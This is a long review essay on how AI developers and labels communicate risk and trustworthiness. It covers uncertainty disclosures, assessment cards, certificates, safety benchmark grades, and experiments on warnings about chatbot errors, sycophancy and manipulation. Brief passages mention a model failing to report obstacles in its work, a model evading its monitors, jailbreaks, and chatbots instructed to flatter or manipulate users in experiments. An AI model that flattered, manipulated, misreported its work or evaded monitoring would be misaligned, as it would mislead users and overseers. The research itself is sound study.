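On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, higher scores mean easier text. "Testers found no way past the safeguard" has seven words and nine syllables and scores about 91, which is very easy. "Testers found one way past the safeguard" gets the same score. Because the formula can score opposite findings the same, it can't measure whether readers understood the finding, let alone whether they trust the developer the right amount. It is still a quick way to spot long sentences. GPT-4's statements averaged 17.6, which is usually interpreted as very difficult, and the scientists' were even harder, at 12.9.

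### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Simplified texts often leave out uncertainty, partly because communicators fear that it will make them look incompetent. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies that give some support to this fear. American participants read a government estimate of an environmental health risk that was given as a range. In the first study, most participants took the range as a sign of honesty. In a follow-up, they were evenly divided on whether it was one, and about a third thought the range made the government seem less competent.

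van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, examined the question in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some readers of the unemployment text saw only the estimate of 1,484,000 people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence stating that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table combines the three topics, and higher ratings mean more uncertainty or more trust.

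| Average rating | No uncertainty stated | Numerical range | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain but had no significant effect on trust in either the number or the writers. The words "somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust in both, although the effect on trust in the writers was small and did not recur in the second experiment. The words may have reduced trust more because they let readers imagine a much wider range, whereas the stated range for unemployment extends only about 5% either side of the estimate. People's prior beliefs about the topics didn't change how they responded to the uncertainty.

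In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) studied how 10,519 people responded to COVID-19 statistics. Giving a numerical range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

However, a more uncertain number deserves less trust, so unchanged trust isn't necessarily a sign of good calibration. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues varied the width of the unemployment range, making the widest four times the narrowest, and used "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" in the verbal versions. People noticed that the number was uncertain, but the amount of uncertainty made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought it was. They trusted the number a little more with the smallest amount of uncertainty than with the middle amount, but trust with the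 largest amount didn't differ significantly from either. The researchers suggest that without context, readers couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow.

Admitting uncertainty is part of a broader choice between informing readers and persuading them. In 2022, John Kerr and colleagues compared persuasive messages with balanced ones, which set out risks as well as benefits and described the quality of the evidence. British participants trusted a balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines as much as a persuasive one, and trusted a balanced message about nuclear power more. On both topics, people who started out neutral or negative trusted the balanced message more. But participants who read the persuasive message about nuclear power supported nuclear power more, even though they found the message less trustworthy. A developer that wants approval for its product therefore can't assume that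 a balanced disclosure will win as much support as a persuasive one.

These results weaken one excuse for leaving numbers out of a safety disclosure. OpenAI, for example, probably wouldn't have lost much trust by stating how many attempts were behind GPT-6 Astra's 0% rate of exceeding its permitted target. For catastrophic risks, developers often have to describe their uncertainty in words, which reduced trust in these experiments. But when nobody knows how large a risk is, the evidence may warrant lower trust.

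### The Impact Assessment Card

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of a plain-language summary of AI risks. An impact assessment is a report on who might benefit from a use of AI, who might be harmed and what the organisation responsible is doing about the risks. The researchers, most of them at Nokia Bell Labs, condensed such reports into a single card. It has a coloured bar showing the system's risk level under the EU's AI Act, a list of benefits, and a table that lists each risk beside the measures against it. It also covers the data the system uses, the accuracy of its models and how to report a problem.

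They tested the card on 235 Americans: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the US population in age, sex and race. Participants read about two imaginary supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a camera that reads number plates in the car park. Each person used the card for one system and a full report for the other. The report covered the same topics in more detail, so the comparison mostly tests presentation.

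After reading about each system, participants wrote an email for or against it. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, while members of the public wrote to whoever had installed the system, to thank them or ask them to remove it. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. To score 5, an email needed a clear recommendation, details specific to the system and a variety of arguments.

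| | Email quality with report | Email quality with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The card helped every group, and members of the public who used it wrote better emails on average than developers who used the report. But the public gained the least from the card, about 1.0 points compared with 1.4 for developers and 1.3 for compliance experts, and saved the smallest share of their time (17%, compared with 21% and 25%). Members of the public averaged 2.3 arguments per email with the card and 1.6 with the report, and 70% of them preferred the card.

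Part of the gain may come from how the researchers scored the emails. Their criteria included risks and mitigations, which the card lists side by side in its most prominent table. Someone who worked through the card from top to bottom would meet most of the criteria. This makes the card useful to someone who needs to write a complaint, but it also makes the gain weaker evidence that the card helped people think about the system.

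The study measured the quality of arguments, not whether trust was calibrated. A well-argued email in favour of a dangerous system could have scored 5. The AI Act treats the face-recognition checkout as high risk and the number-plate reader as limited risk, so the design could have yielded some evidence on whether people can tell riskier systems from less risky ones. However, none of the five measures checked whether people rejected the checkout more often than the number-plate reader, or whether the card widened that gap.

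Some design choices seem intended to raise trust in any system. Bogucka and colleagues added the company's registered address partly to reinforce readers' "trust and assurance", but an address doesn't show whether a company is careful. The card also isn't especially plain. An early version had a reading level suited to 16- and 17-year-olds, well above the eighth-grade limit that the FDA recommends for nonprescription medicines.

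Brevity doesn't always reassure people, though. One developer in the study thought the card was so simple that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which non-experts found a short summary of an AI model easier to understand than longer ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it. Judging by the experiments on easy science texts, their trust should have risen. Perhaps it fell because cutting a document leaves visible gaps, unlike replacing its technical terms.

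### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that gathers about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models. For each result, the website shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are public, how well the test is documented, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. The website is largely about missing details, which Anka Reuel and other Stanford researchers also criticised in the GPT-6 Astra system card.

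The website shows visitors a summary mode by default and lets them switch to a more technical research mode. Where the research mode lists missing settings by name, the summary might read, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The summary also has three short notes on each test, covering what the test measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. Most simplification removes caveats, so giving them a fixed place is unusual, and it might counteract the confidence that easy wording tends to produce. The website gives no letter grades, which avoids some of the halo effects that grades can cause.

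Whether lay readers would benefit is unknown. The summary mode is intended for regulators, policy staff and other non-technical readers who use test results to make decisions. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the design, all of them technical evaluators, AI engineers or policy workers. The feedback was mostly positive, and one policy interviewee praised how much time it saved. A systematic usability test is still to come, and it might not include the general public.

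The website's own data suggest that such a test should look for caveats that are too common to help readers compare models. At least one setting needed to repeat the AI test is missing for 96.5% of the results. A caveat beside nearly every score can rightly make readers more cautious about AI test results in general, but it can't help them choose between two models that both carry it, just as Chrome's "Not secure" warning would have been of little use when most websites lacked encryption. The note on who reported a score may have the same weakness for now, because 98.2% of model-test pairings have results from only one party. Where several organisations did report a score on the same measure, their results differed by more than the website's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases, so readers have good reason to want a second source.

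## Quality labels and certificates on AI products

The Evaluation Cards website shows people the caveats on an AI test and leaves them to judge how much each one matters. A quality label replaces that judgment with a grade or a pass-or-fail certificate. Shoppers can take in a label at a glance, which helps because so few of them will open a system card, but they depend on whoever set the standard.

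### A traffic light for trustworthiness

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria 16 invented products, each with its own picture and invented brand. Half were smart fridges and half were voice assistants. Four products had no label, and the other 12 had a traffic light showing red, yellow or green. Participants had read beforehand that the colour showed how well a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, which include privacy, transparency and human oversight.

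The better the grade, the more participants trusted a product and the more willing they were to use it. They also said they would pay more for a better grade, with the largest difference between green and red. Advertising slogans such as "Listens. Thinks things through." made no difference to their ratings. The grades didn't change what participants thought of the brands either, though participants saw only one product from each brand before rating the brand.

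Participants distinguished between the labels, but the labelled products didn't differ in quality. Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, reasoning that nobody yet has objective criteria for grading a whole AI product. The results show how people respond to a grade they accept, and people would presumably respond the same way to a wrong grade.

How much a real label helped would depend on how often it was right. Suppose a label has only two grades, people trust green products $\Delta$ points more than red ones, and the label gives both good and bad products the correct grade with probability $q$. The difference in trust between good and bad products is then

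$$D = (2q - 1)\,\Delta.$$

If $\Delta$ is 20 points and a label is right 90% of the time, people trust the good products 16 points more than the bad ones. If the label is right half the time, they trust both equally, and if it is right only 40% of the time, they trust the bad products 4 points more. An experiment that assigns grades at random can estimate $\Delta$ but not $q$.

Even the estimate of $\Delta$ is probably too high for a shop, because participants had just learned what the label meant, looked at each product for at least four seconds and saw all three colours in quick succession. In the French supermarket trial, fewer than half the shoppers in the Nutri-Score shops had noticed labels on the products.

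People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to the grades than other participants did, trusting green products more and red ones less. This result was exploratory, and Pfeuffer warns that very low ratings of the red products may have distorted it. If it holds up, a label would be least useful to people who know little about AI.

### Products without a label

Participants rated the unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light. This is a sensible guess without any information, because someone who expects a third of products to deserve each colour will be right on average by guessing yellow. Pfeuffer, however, treats it as a bias and argues that the law should make graded labels compulsory.

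The guess becomes a mistake when companies choose whether to show their grades. Erlei and colleagues describe an economic argument, called unravelling, that voluntary disclosure should still work if quality is verifiable and disclosure costs nothing. Companies with green products show their grades. Customers can then infer that an unlabelled product is yellow or red, so companies with yellow products gain by showing theirs too. In the end only red products are unlabelled, and everyone knows that a missing label means red.

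That argument assumes that customers think worse of a product because it has no label, but participants in the traffic-light study didn't. If real shoppers behave like them, a company with a red product does better by hiding its grade, one with a yellow product does equally well either way, and only companies with green products benefit from disclosure. These incentives support a compulsory label more strongly than the supposed bias does.

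People might judge a product more harshly for lacking a certificate than for lacking a traffic-light label. A certificate has no failing grade, so people can compare an unlabelled product only with ones that passed. With a traffic-light label, they can also compare it with products marked red, which may make it look better. But Pfeuffer points out that people may be unsure what a missing certificate means, since perhaps nobody has assessed the product yet.

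### Trust before and after use

Researchers disagree about whether certificates raise trust in AI. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) found in a survey of 302 people that labels raised trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect, though they did increase trust in the system among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted someone to verify the AI system, yet they understood verification seals least. A later paper, *Beyond Black Boxes*, again concludes that certification labels increase AI adoption by raising trust.

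*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) also reports mixed results from earlier research. It describes a proposed "trust tipping point", where a label raises trust in a system of low trustworthiness but adds nothing once the system is good enough. If that is right, giving the same certificate to a good system and a mediocre one would raise trust only in the mediocre one, making it harder for people to tell them apart.

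The issuer's reputation matters partly because lay readers can't inspect the basis for a certificate and have to rely on the issuer's name. Some interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) accepted the idea of developers certifying their own systems, provided outsiders could examine the method. Only specialists could realistically do this. Another interviewee wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

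Wischnewski's group has since tracked people's trust in an AI system from before they used it until afterwards. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the experiment by the consultancy OwnYourAI, 644 people used the system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, those who saw a certificate reported more trust (3.53 against 3.19) and less vigilance (3.67 against 3.87) than those who didn't. Unreliable systems could carry the certificate too, so it reassured people without showing that a system was reliable.

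After people had used the system, their trust and vigilance depended mainly on its reliability, and the certificate no longer directly affected either. It still affected trust indirectly, because people were more disappointed by an unreliable system if it was certified, and their disappointment lowered their trust. OwnYourAI also reports that the certificate helped users of unreliable systems follow correct advice more often. The consultancy mentions no improvement in rejecting wrong advice, which good reliance also requires.

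Experience could overrule the certificate because the participants saw how well the system performed. People often don't find out when an AI system has harmed them. If a system fails in a share $p$ of uses and the user notices a share $d$ of the failures, the chance that someone notices at least one failure in $n$ uses is

$$1 - (1 - pd)^n.$$

Suppose, using invented rates, that an AI system is wrong 10% of the time and its user notices every error. The user has an 88% chance of seeing an error within 20 uses. Now suppose that a chatbot exposes private information in one conversation in 10,000 and users notice one leak in ten. After 1,000 conversations each, only about 1% of users will have noticed a leak. The other 99% have no reason to revise the trust that a certificate gave them. Similarly, rejected loan applicants rarely learn whether the bank's model assessed them unfairly. For harms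 like these, a mistaken certificate could mislead people until a researcher, journalist or regulator exposed it.

A certificate can also become wrong after it is issued. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of university students who used AI-written course materials that a person had checked, warns that materials can keep a "verified" label without careful checking if their volume grows or an update changes the model's output. The students trusted a checker they knew from tutorials, so they might not have noticed if the checking had become cursory. The study recommends recording who checked what, and when. The date would be particularly useful on an AI model's certificate. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by only 11 weeks, and users would have learned little from the older model's certificate about the newer one's failure to mention obstacles.

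### A market with good and bad systems

In what economists call a "market for lemons", buyers can't tell good products from bad ones (the "lemons"). Buyers will pay only what an average product is worth, so some sellers of good products leave. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more sellers of good products leave.

Erlei and colleagues designed their experiment on delegating decisions to AI to resemble such a market, but they fixed prices so they could study the buyers alone. Each AI system had one score for its accuracy in tests and another for the quality of its training data. Good systems scored well on both. Bad systems all had poor training data and worked badly in use, but a third of them still had a high accuracy score, as a real model can do well on a benchmark and fail with customers.

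Some participants saw neither score, some saw only the accuracy score (partial disclosure), and 30 people saw both (full disclosure). Three, six or nine out of ten systems were bad. The researchers didn't tell participants how many, but participants could try to learn this because they found out after each decision whether the answer was right.

A correct answer earned 30 coins, so a good system earned an average of 27 coins per decision and a bad one 4.5. Based on earlier studies, the researchers assumed that people deciding on their own would be right 55% of the time and earn an average of 16.5 coins.

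Take the market with six bad systems. Someone who chooses at random has a 40% chance of getting a good one and can expect

$$0.4 \times 27 + 0.6 \times 4.5 = 13.5 \text{ coins},$$

which is 3 fewer than they would earn alone. Now suppose they see the accuracy scores and choose a system with a high one. All the good systems have a high score, and so do a third of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence,

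$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{high score}) = \frac{0.4 \times 1}{0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Put more simply, six systems have a high score and four of them are good. The expected payoff is now

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 27 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 4.5 = 19.5 \text{ coins},$$

or 3 more than working alone. A person of average ability who cared only about coins would therefore never delegate without the scores and always delegate with them. In the market with three bad systems they would always delegate, and in the one with nine they would delegate only under full disclosure.

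Participants behaved quite differently. The table combines those who saw no scores with those who saw the accuracy scores, because the two groups' delegation rates did not differ significantly. The last column shows how much the accuracy scores improved people's results, with coins converted into correct answers.

| Bad systems out of ten | Good systems among those with a high accuracy score | Decisions delegated | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
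|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 33% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Partial disclosure helped because it improved people's choice of system. A low accuracy score always meant a bad system, so participants could rule out most of the bad ones without any arithmetic. Deciding whether to delegate at all was harder, because participants had to estimate how many bad systems remained and compare the result with their own ability. Their estimates of the number of bad systems were too high when there were three and too low when there were six or nine, and hardly improved with practice.

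The benefit also shrank as bad systems became more common. When nine out of ten were bad, even a system with a high score was probably a bad one. A voluntary AI safety certificate with lax checks would also be less reliable in a market full of careless developers, where people need it most.

Under full disclosure, participants could identify with certainty the one good system among ten, which was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. By answering the rest themselves, they lost an average of 147 coins, equivalent to about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI, but they didn't test these explanations. They also mention risk aversion, but their data don't support it, because participants' stated willingness to take risks didn't predict how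 much they delegated. Across the whole experiment, people who were more familiar with the task or more interested in technology delegated less, which fits overconfidence or a preference for doing the work oneself. Perhaps the nine bad systems also made participants suspicious of the good one.

Still, with full disclosure, participants got three more answers right out of every ten than people in the same market who saw no scores. Refusing to delegate can also be reasonable outside an experiment. Someone with a mole may want a doctor to look at it despite a 90% accurate app, because they have more to lose than the 30 coins at stake in the experiment.

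In one respect, the experiment probably exaggerates what a label can achieve. The bad systems were right 15% of the time on questions with two possible answers, far worse than tossing a coin. Real AI products are seldom that bad, so people would gain less by avoiding the worst ones.

### What patients look for on a label

Labels can also list several facts about an AI product instead of combining them into a grade. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026) tested which facts matter to patients. In a survey of 340 Americans, participants imagined that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. They saw 16 pairs of labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table shows how many percentage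 points each change to a label added to the chance that people chose the device.

| Change to the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a regulator's approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High accuracy instead of low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Mentions that a health care provider checks the results | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Mentions the benefit over usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Shares data only if patients opt in, instead of unless they opt out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
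| Mentions endorsement by medical experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External validation instead of internal | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive safety audits instead of reactive ones | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A survey of 3,000 American adults had similar results. MLO's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* (2026) reports that people trusted medical AI more if it performed well, had a regulator's approval and worked alongside a clinician.

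The approval and safety rows in the table aren't comparable, so they don't show that patients care about approval and not about safety. Zhu compared a label that mentioned approval with one that didn't, but every label mentioned safety management, and only the type of audit varied. Patients might well have avoided a device whose label described no audits. Many Americans overestimate what the FDA requires of a drug, so approval could also matter partly because people assume it covers safety.

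The rows with two versions are more informative about calibration, because they show whether people can tell a better practice from a worse one. Patients clearly preferred high accuracy to low. They hardly distinguished internal validation from external validation, in which developers test a model on data from elsewhere. Internal validation can miss failures in other hospitals or other groups of patients. Patients didn't distinguish proactive audits from reactive ones at all. AI safety disclosures contain many differences like these, and a developer with weak practices could describe them accurately without losing much trust.

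The label also affected trust more among patients with high health literacy. High accuracy raised the chance of trust by 22 points in this group and by 11 points among those with low health literacy. Because 78% of participants held at least a bachelor's degree, the average effects could be smaller in the general population.

In a second experiment, the same people rated labels one at a time. They called the label easy to understand in 84% of ratings, but nobody tested whether they had understood it. They said they would trust the heart monitor's results in 71% of ratings and that they would seek a second opinion in 63%. Many people must have said both, so a high trust rating doesn't always mean blind reliance.

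### Benchmark grades for AI models

In December 2024 MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for testing the speed of AI hardware, launched a benchmark called AILuminate. It grades language models on how often they give unsafe answers, somewhat as Nutri-Score grades food on nutrition. The testers send each model thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm, hate and bad medical or legal advice. Other AI models judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. MLCommons keeps about half of the prompts secret so that developers can't train a model to pass them.

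The grade depends mostly on how a model compares with a reference, which MLCommons built from the results of smaller, openly available models.

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times the reference rate |
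| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

"Good" therefore means roughly as safe as the reference, which isn't how most people would read it. If the reference gave unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts, models with rates of 1.1% and 2.9% would both be graded "Good", although the second gives unsafe answers more than twice as often. If MLCommons later chose a safer reference, a model's grade could drop even though the model hadn't changed.

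Unlike nearly everything in OpenAI's announcements and safety overview, the grades compare models from different developers on the same test. In the first results, two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 were graded Very Good, OpenAI's GPT-4o was graded Good, and no model was graded Excellent. A lay reader could use the grades to choose between models, at least for the hazards that AILuminate covers.

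The first version tested models only on single prompts of the kind that an ordinary user or an unskilled wrongdoer might write. In October 2025, MLCommons published an early version of a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Neither benchmark measures the risk of losing control of a model, so a model could be rated Excellent and still be good at evading its monitors.

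MLCommons intended the original grades for organisations that build, buy or regulate AI, and said they were not a tool for consumers. That was reasonable, since a procurement team can look up the reference rate and the list of hazards. But the names of the grades are ordinary words of praise, and magazines reported them to general readers as soon as they came out. If a developer quoted "Very Good" in an advertisement, few customers would see the disclaimer.

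## Warnings and stated limitations of AI systems

The disclaimer most people see is the line beneath a chatbot's text box, such as "AI can make mistakes". It applies to every model and every answer, so it doesn't help readers tell a good chatbot from a bad one, or a question the chatbot handles well from one it handles badly. Warnings ought to make people more vigilant, whereas certificates can make them less so, but a warning this general may have little effect. In 2026 researchers tested several warnings that were more specific.

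### Risk cards for health questions

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask chatbots about their health. The researchers cite a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a tool such as ChatGPT for health information or advice in the past year.

The experiment had 500 American participants. A baseline group of 116 saw only the standard "AI can make mistakes" line in a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example conversation, and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's answer. In one example, a user mentions a partner and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

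The cards came in four versions. They covered either the general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without extra cards explaining why the risks arise (for instance, that a model produces text by probability and can't reliably trace its sources). Everyone then saw the same five conversations about prediabetes, low mood, loneliness, knee pain and eating habits, with answers written by ChatGPT. Finally, they rated their trust in chatbots for health information from 1 to 5.

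Average trust was 3.13 in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who had read cards. Researchers often express such a gap as $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary:

$$d = \frac{2.73 - 3.13}{0.90} \approx -0.44$$

Zhou and colleagues report −0.45, presumably from unrounded figures. At that effect size, about two-thirds of the baseline group trusted chatbots more than the average card reader did. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones ($d$ = −0.26), even though the examples on both were about health. Explaining the mechanism made no significant difference.

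The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.97 out of 5 in the baseline group and 3.85 among card readers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' comments suggest a reason. Many wrote that they would verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. One thought every example should have produced a warning to "CONSULT A REAL DOCTOR". The FDA advises against offering a similar catch-all answer in tests of drug labels.

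Some participants also misunderstood the cards. One thought a privacy example showed that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. The researchers had kept the wording of risk lists written for specialists, so plainer wording might have caused fewer mistakes.

The effects varied with how much people knew about AI, which the researchers measured with two multiple-choice questions. In the baseline group, people who knew the least trusted chatbots the most and were the most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust mainly among people who knew little about AI. The researchers' regression implies a fall of roughly 0.7 points for someone who got both questions wrong and 0.1 for someone who got both right, although these estimates are imprecise. Confidence rose only among the most knowledgeable, and it fell among people who don't enjoy analytical thinking. These analyses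 were exploratory and included about ten such tests. The evidence that the effect on confidence varied with knowledge ($p$ = 0.001) is fairly convincing, but the similar result for trust ($p$ = 0.033) could be a fluke.

The researchers also asked how comfortable people would be using a chatbot and a search engine for five kinds of task. The table shows how much the cards reduced the preference for a chatbot.

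| Task | Effect of the cards ($d$) |
|---|---|
| Managing a condition such as joint pain | −0.30 |
| Medical questions | −0.29 |
| Support with low mood or anxiety | −0.25 (not significant) |
| Diet, exercise and sleep | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Company when lonely | −0.07 (not significant) |

Company was the only task for which every group preferred the chatbot. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people perceive the chatbot's immediacy and lack of judgement more easily than the risks described on the cards. The preference may owe just as much to the alternative, a list of links, which offers little company even if some of the links lead to online communities.

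### Whether the lower trust was more accurate

Zhou and colleagues say the cards correct miscalibrated trust, but their experiment can't show this. All participants judged chatbots in general after seeing the same five conversations, so the experiment couldn't test whether the cards helped people trust better models more than worse ones. The result is an average shift in trust of −0.40 points. It is also unknown whether 3.13 or 2.73 was closer to the trust that chatbots deserve on these questions. If chatbots answer such questions well, the cards may have discouraged people from taking useful advice.

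The researchers argue that the cards brought the views of the least knowledgeable people closer to those of the most knowledgeable. This argument uses informed opinion as the benchmark, but two multiple-choice questions are a weak basis for deciding who is informed. The argument is also partly circular, because one of the questions is about how to treat information from a language model, and answering that it is generally more trustworthy than internet sources counts as wrong. People who trust chatbots more will therefore tend to score lower, whatever they know about how the technology works.

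Changes in confidence are also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues expected a good warning to raise confidence, but the people who knew least were the most confident, so some of them probably should have become less confident. To tell whether a change was an improvement, a study would have to check whether people made good decisions about when to use a chatbot.

The experiment doesn't show the effect of the warning "AI can make mistakes", because every group saw it. The baseline group read no cards, so the fall in trust could come partly from spending several minutes reading about AI's errors, whatever the cards said.

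### Warning people about flattery

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested a simpler notice with a proper control group. Sycophantic AI flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, such as a time they had excluded someone. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. After eight exchanges, participants rated the chatbot and said how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves.

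One group saw no warning, and each of the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The plainest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second also stated that the chatbot was AI and added "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third repeated the second and also mentioned "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

The plain banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that recent legislative proposals on the social use of AI focus on this kind of notice. The table below gives the effects of the other two, compared with no banner ($d$, with 95% confidence intervals for the last two rows).

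| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Wish to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

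Only the first four rows are statistically significant. The effects on trust were small. Even at −0.18, about 57% of people who saw no banner trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw the warning did, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

The figures show a less clear contrast between what people thought of the chatbot and how it influenced them than the paper's title suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest meaningful effect. The intervals for people's belief that they were in the right extend to −0.19 and −0.20, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. The estimates themselves, −0.08 and −0.09, are only slightly smaller than the −0.11 for trust in the chatbot's performance, which counts as a real change in opinion. By the 0.15 standard, five of the eight changes in opinion in the table were too small to matter. The firmest null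 result is for the longest warning's effect on the wish to repair the conflict, where the interval excludes any improvement larger than 0.09. Overall, the banners had little effect on opinions and no demonstrated effect on what people intended to do. The researchers did not check whether participants actually apologised.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations for why the warnings had so little influence:

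- Warnings may affect people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works through feelings such as being understood. The researchers cite earlier work in which flattery influenced people even though they recognised it as insincere.
- People may accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but doubt that it is flattering *them*.
- A warning may make people feel that they understand the system, and so more willing to rely on it.

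The data bear only on the first explanation. Participants rated how far the chatbot made them feel understood, validated and cared for, and neither explicit banner lowered these ratings. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment didn't change those feelings to see whether people's judgement of the conflict would change too. To test the second explanation, researchers could ask participants whether the chatbot had flattered them and whether it would flatter other people. To test the third, they could ask people how well they understood the chatbot and compare the answers with their actual understanding.

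The experiment also had no chatbot that pushed back, so it didn't measure how much the flattery influenced people. The researchers rely on an earlier study for that. If the influence was weak in this experiment, even a perfect warning could have reduced it only slightly.

The same gap limits the experiment as evidence about calibration. Some loss of trust was warranted, because this chatbot had instructions to side with the user. But the banner might have lowered trust in an honest chatbot just as much.

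### Warnings about particular answers

A banner applies to a whole conversation, so the user has to work out which messages it concerns. A more specific warning may have more influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. The interface lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's ethics ($d$ = −0.85), good intentions (−0.84) and reliability (−0.78). It had a smaller effect on how far they intended to rely on the chatbot's advice (−0.52), but even that was several times the banners' effect on any outcome. The comparison is loose because the chatbots and tasks were different. Still, the drop in intended reliance is evidence that warnings can change more than opinions.

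The two groups still rated the advice differently after the researchers told them about the chatbot's real incentive. By then, both groups also trusted AI in general less than before. They may have overcorrected, since one manipulative chatbot is weak evidence about others.

In *Safety Nudges* (2026), users who received warnings during their own chatbot conversations afterwards reported that the answers were less consistently correct, but their overall trust stayed largely the same. This is closer to what calibration requires, because users seem to have become more doubtful about individual answers rather than about chatbots in general. But the study compared the period with warnings to the previous month, so something else could have caused the change, and more doubt is useful only if users doubt the answers that are wrong. In a follow-up, 13 people described the warnings as a reminder,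 a check, a source of reassurance or a safety net. A user who thinks of them as a safety net might assume that an answer without a warning is safe.

According to Zhou and colleagues, experiments including *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) show that measures such as a persistent disclaimer can reduce over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, although the effects vary between tasks and users. A warning that made people reject all advice would also reduce over-reliance, so a test has to count how often they still follow correct advice.

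### Showing people where a classifier fails

Unlike the chatbot experiments, the study by Ventura and colleagues had a record of how often the AI was right. Its 418 British participants each judged 15 predictions from a system that estimates whether a photographed skin lesion is melanoma, a dangerous cancer. For each prediction, they saw the photograph, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the pixels that had influenced it. They then rated their trust in the prediction from 0 to 100 and estimated its accuracy. The most accurate tenth of estimators could earn a bonus.

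Before the cases, each participant received one of five introductions to the system. The fullest one disclosed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the system's prediction.

| Introduction | Average trust in the predictions |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two examples of confident predictions | 70 |
| Two examples of unconfident predictions | 71 |
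| One example of each | 71 |
| One example of each, plus the limitation | 73 |

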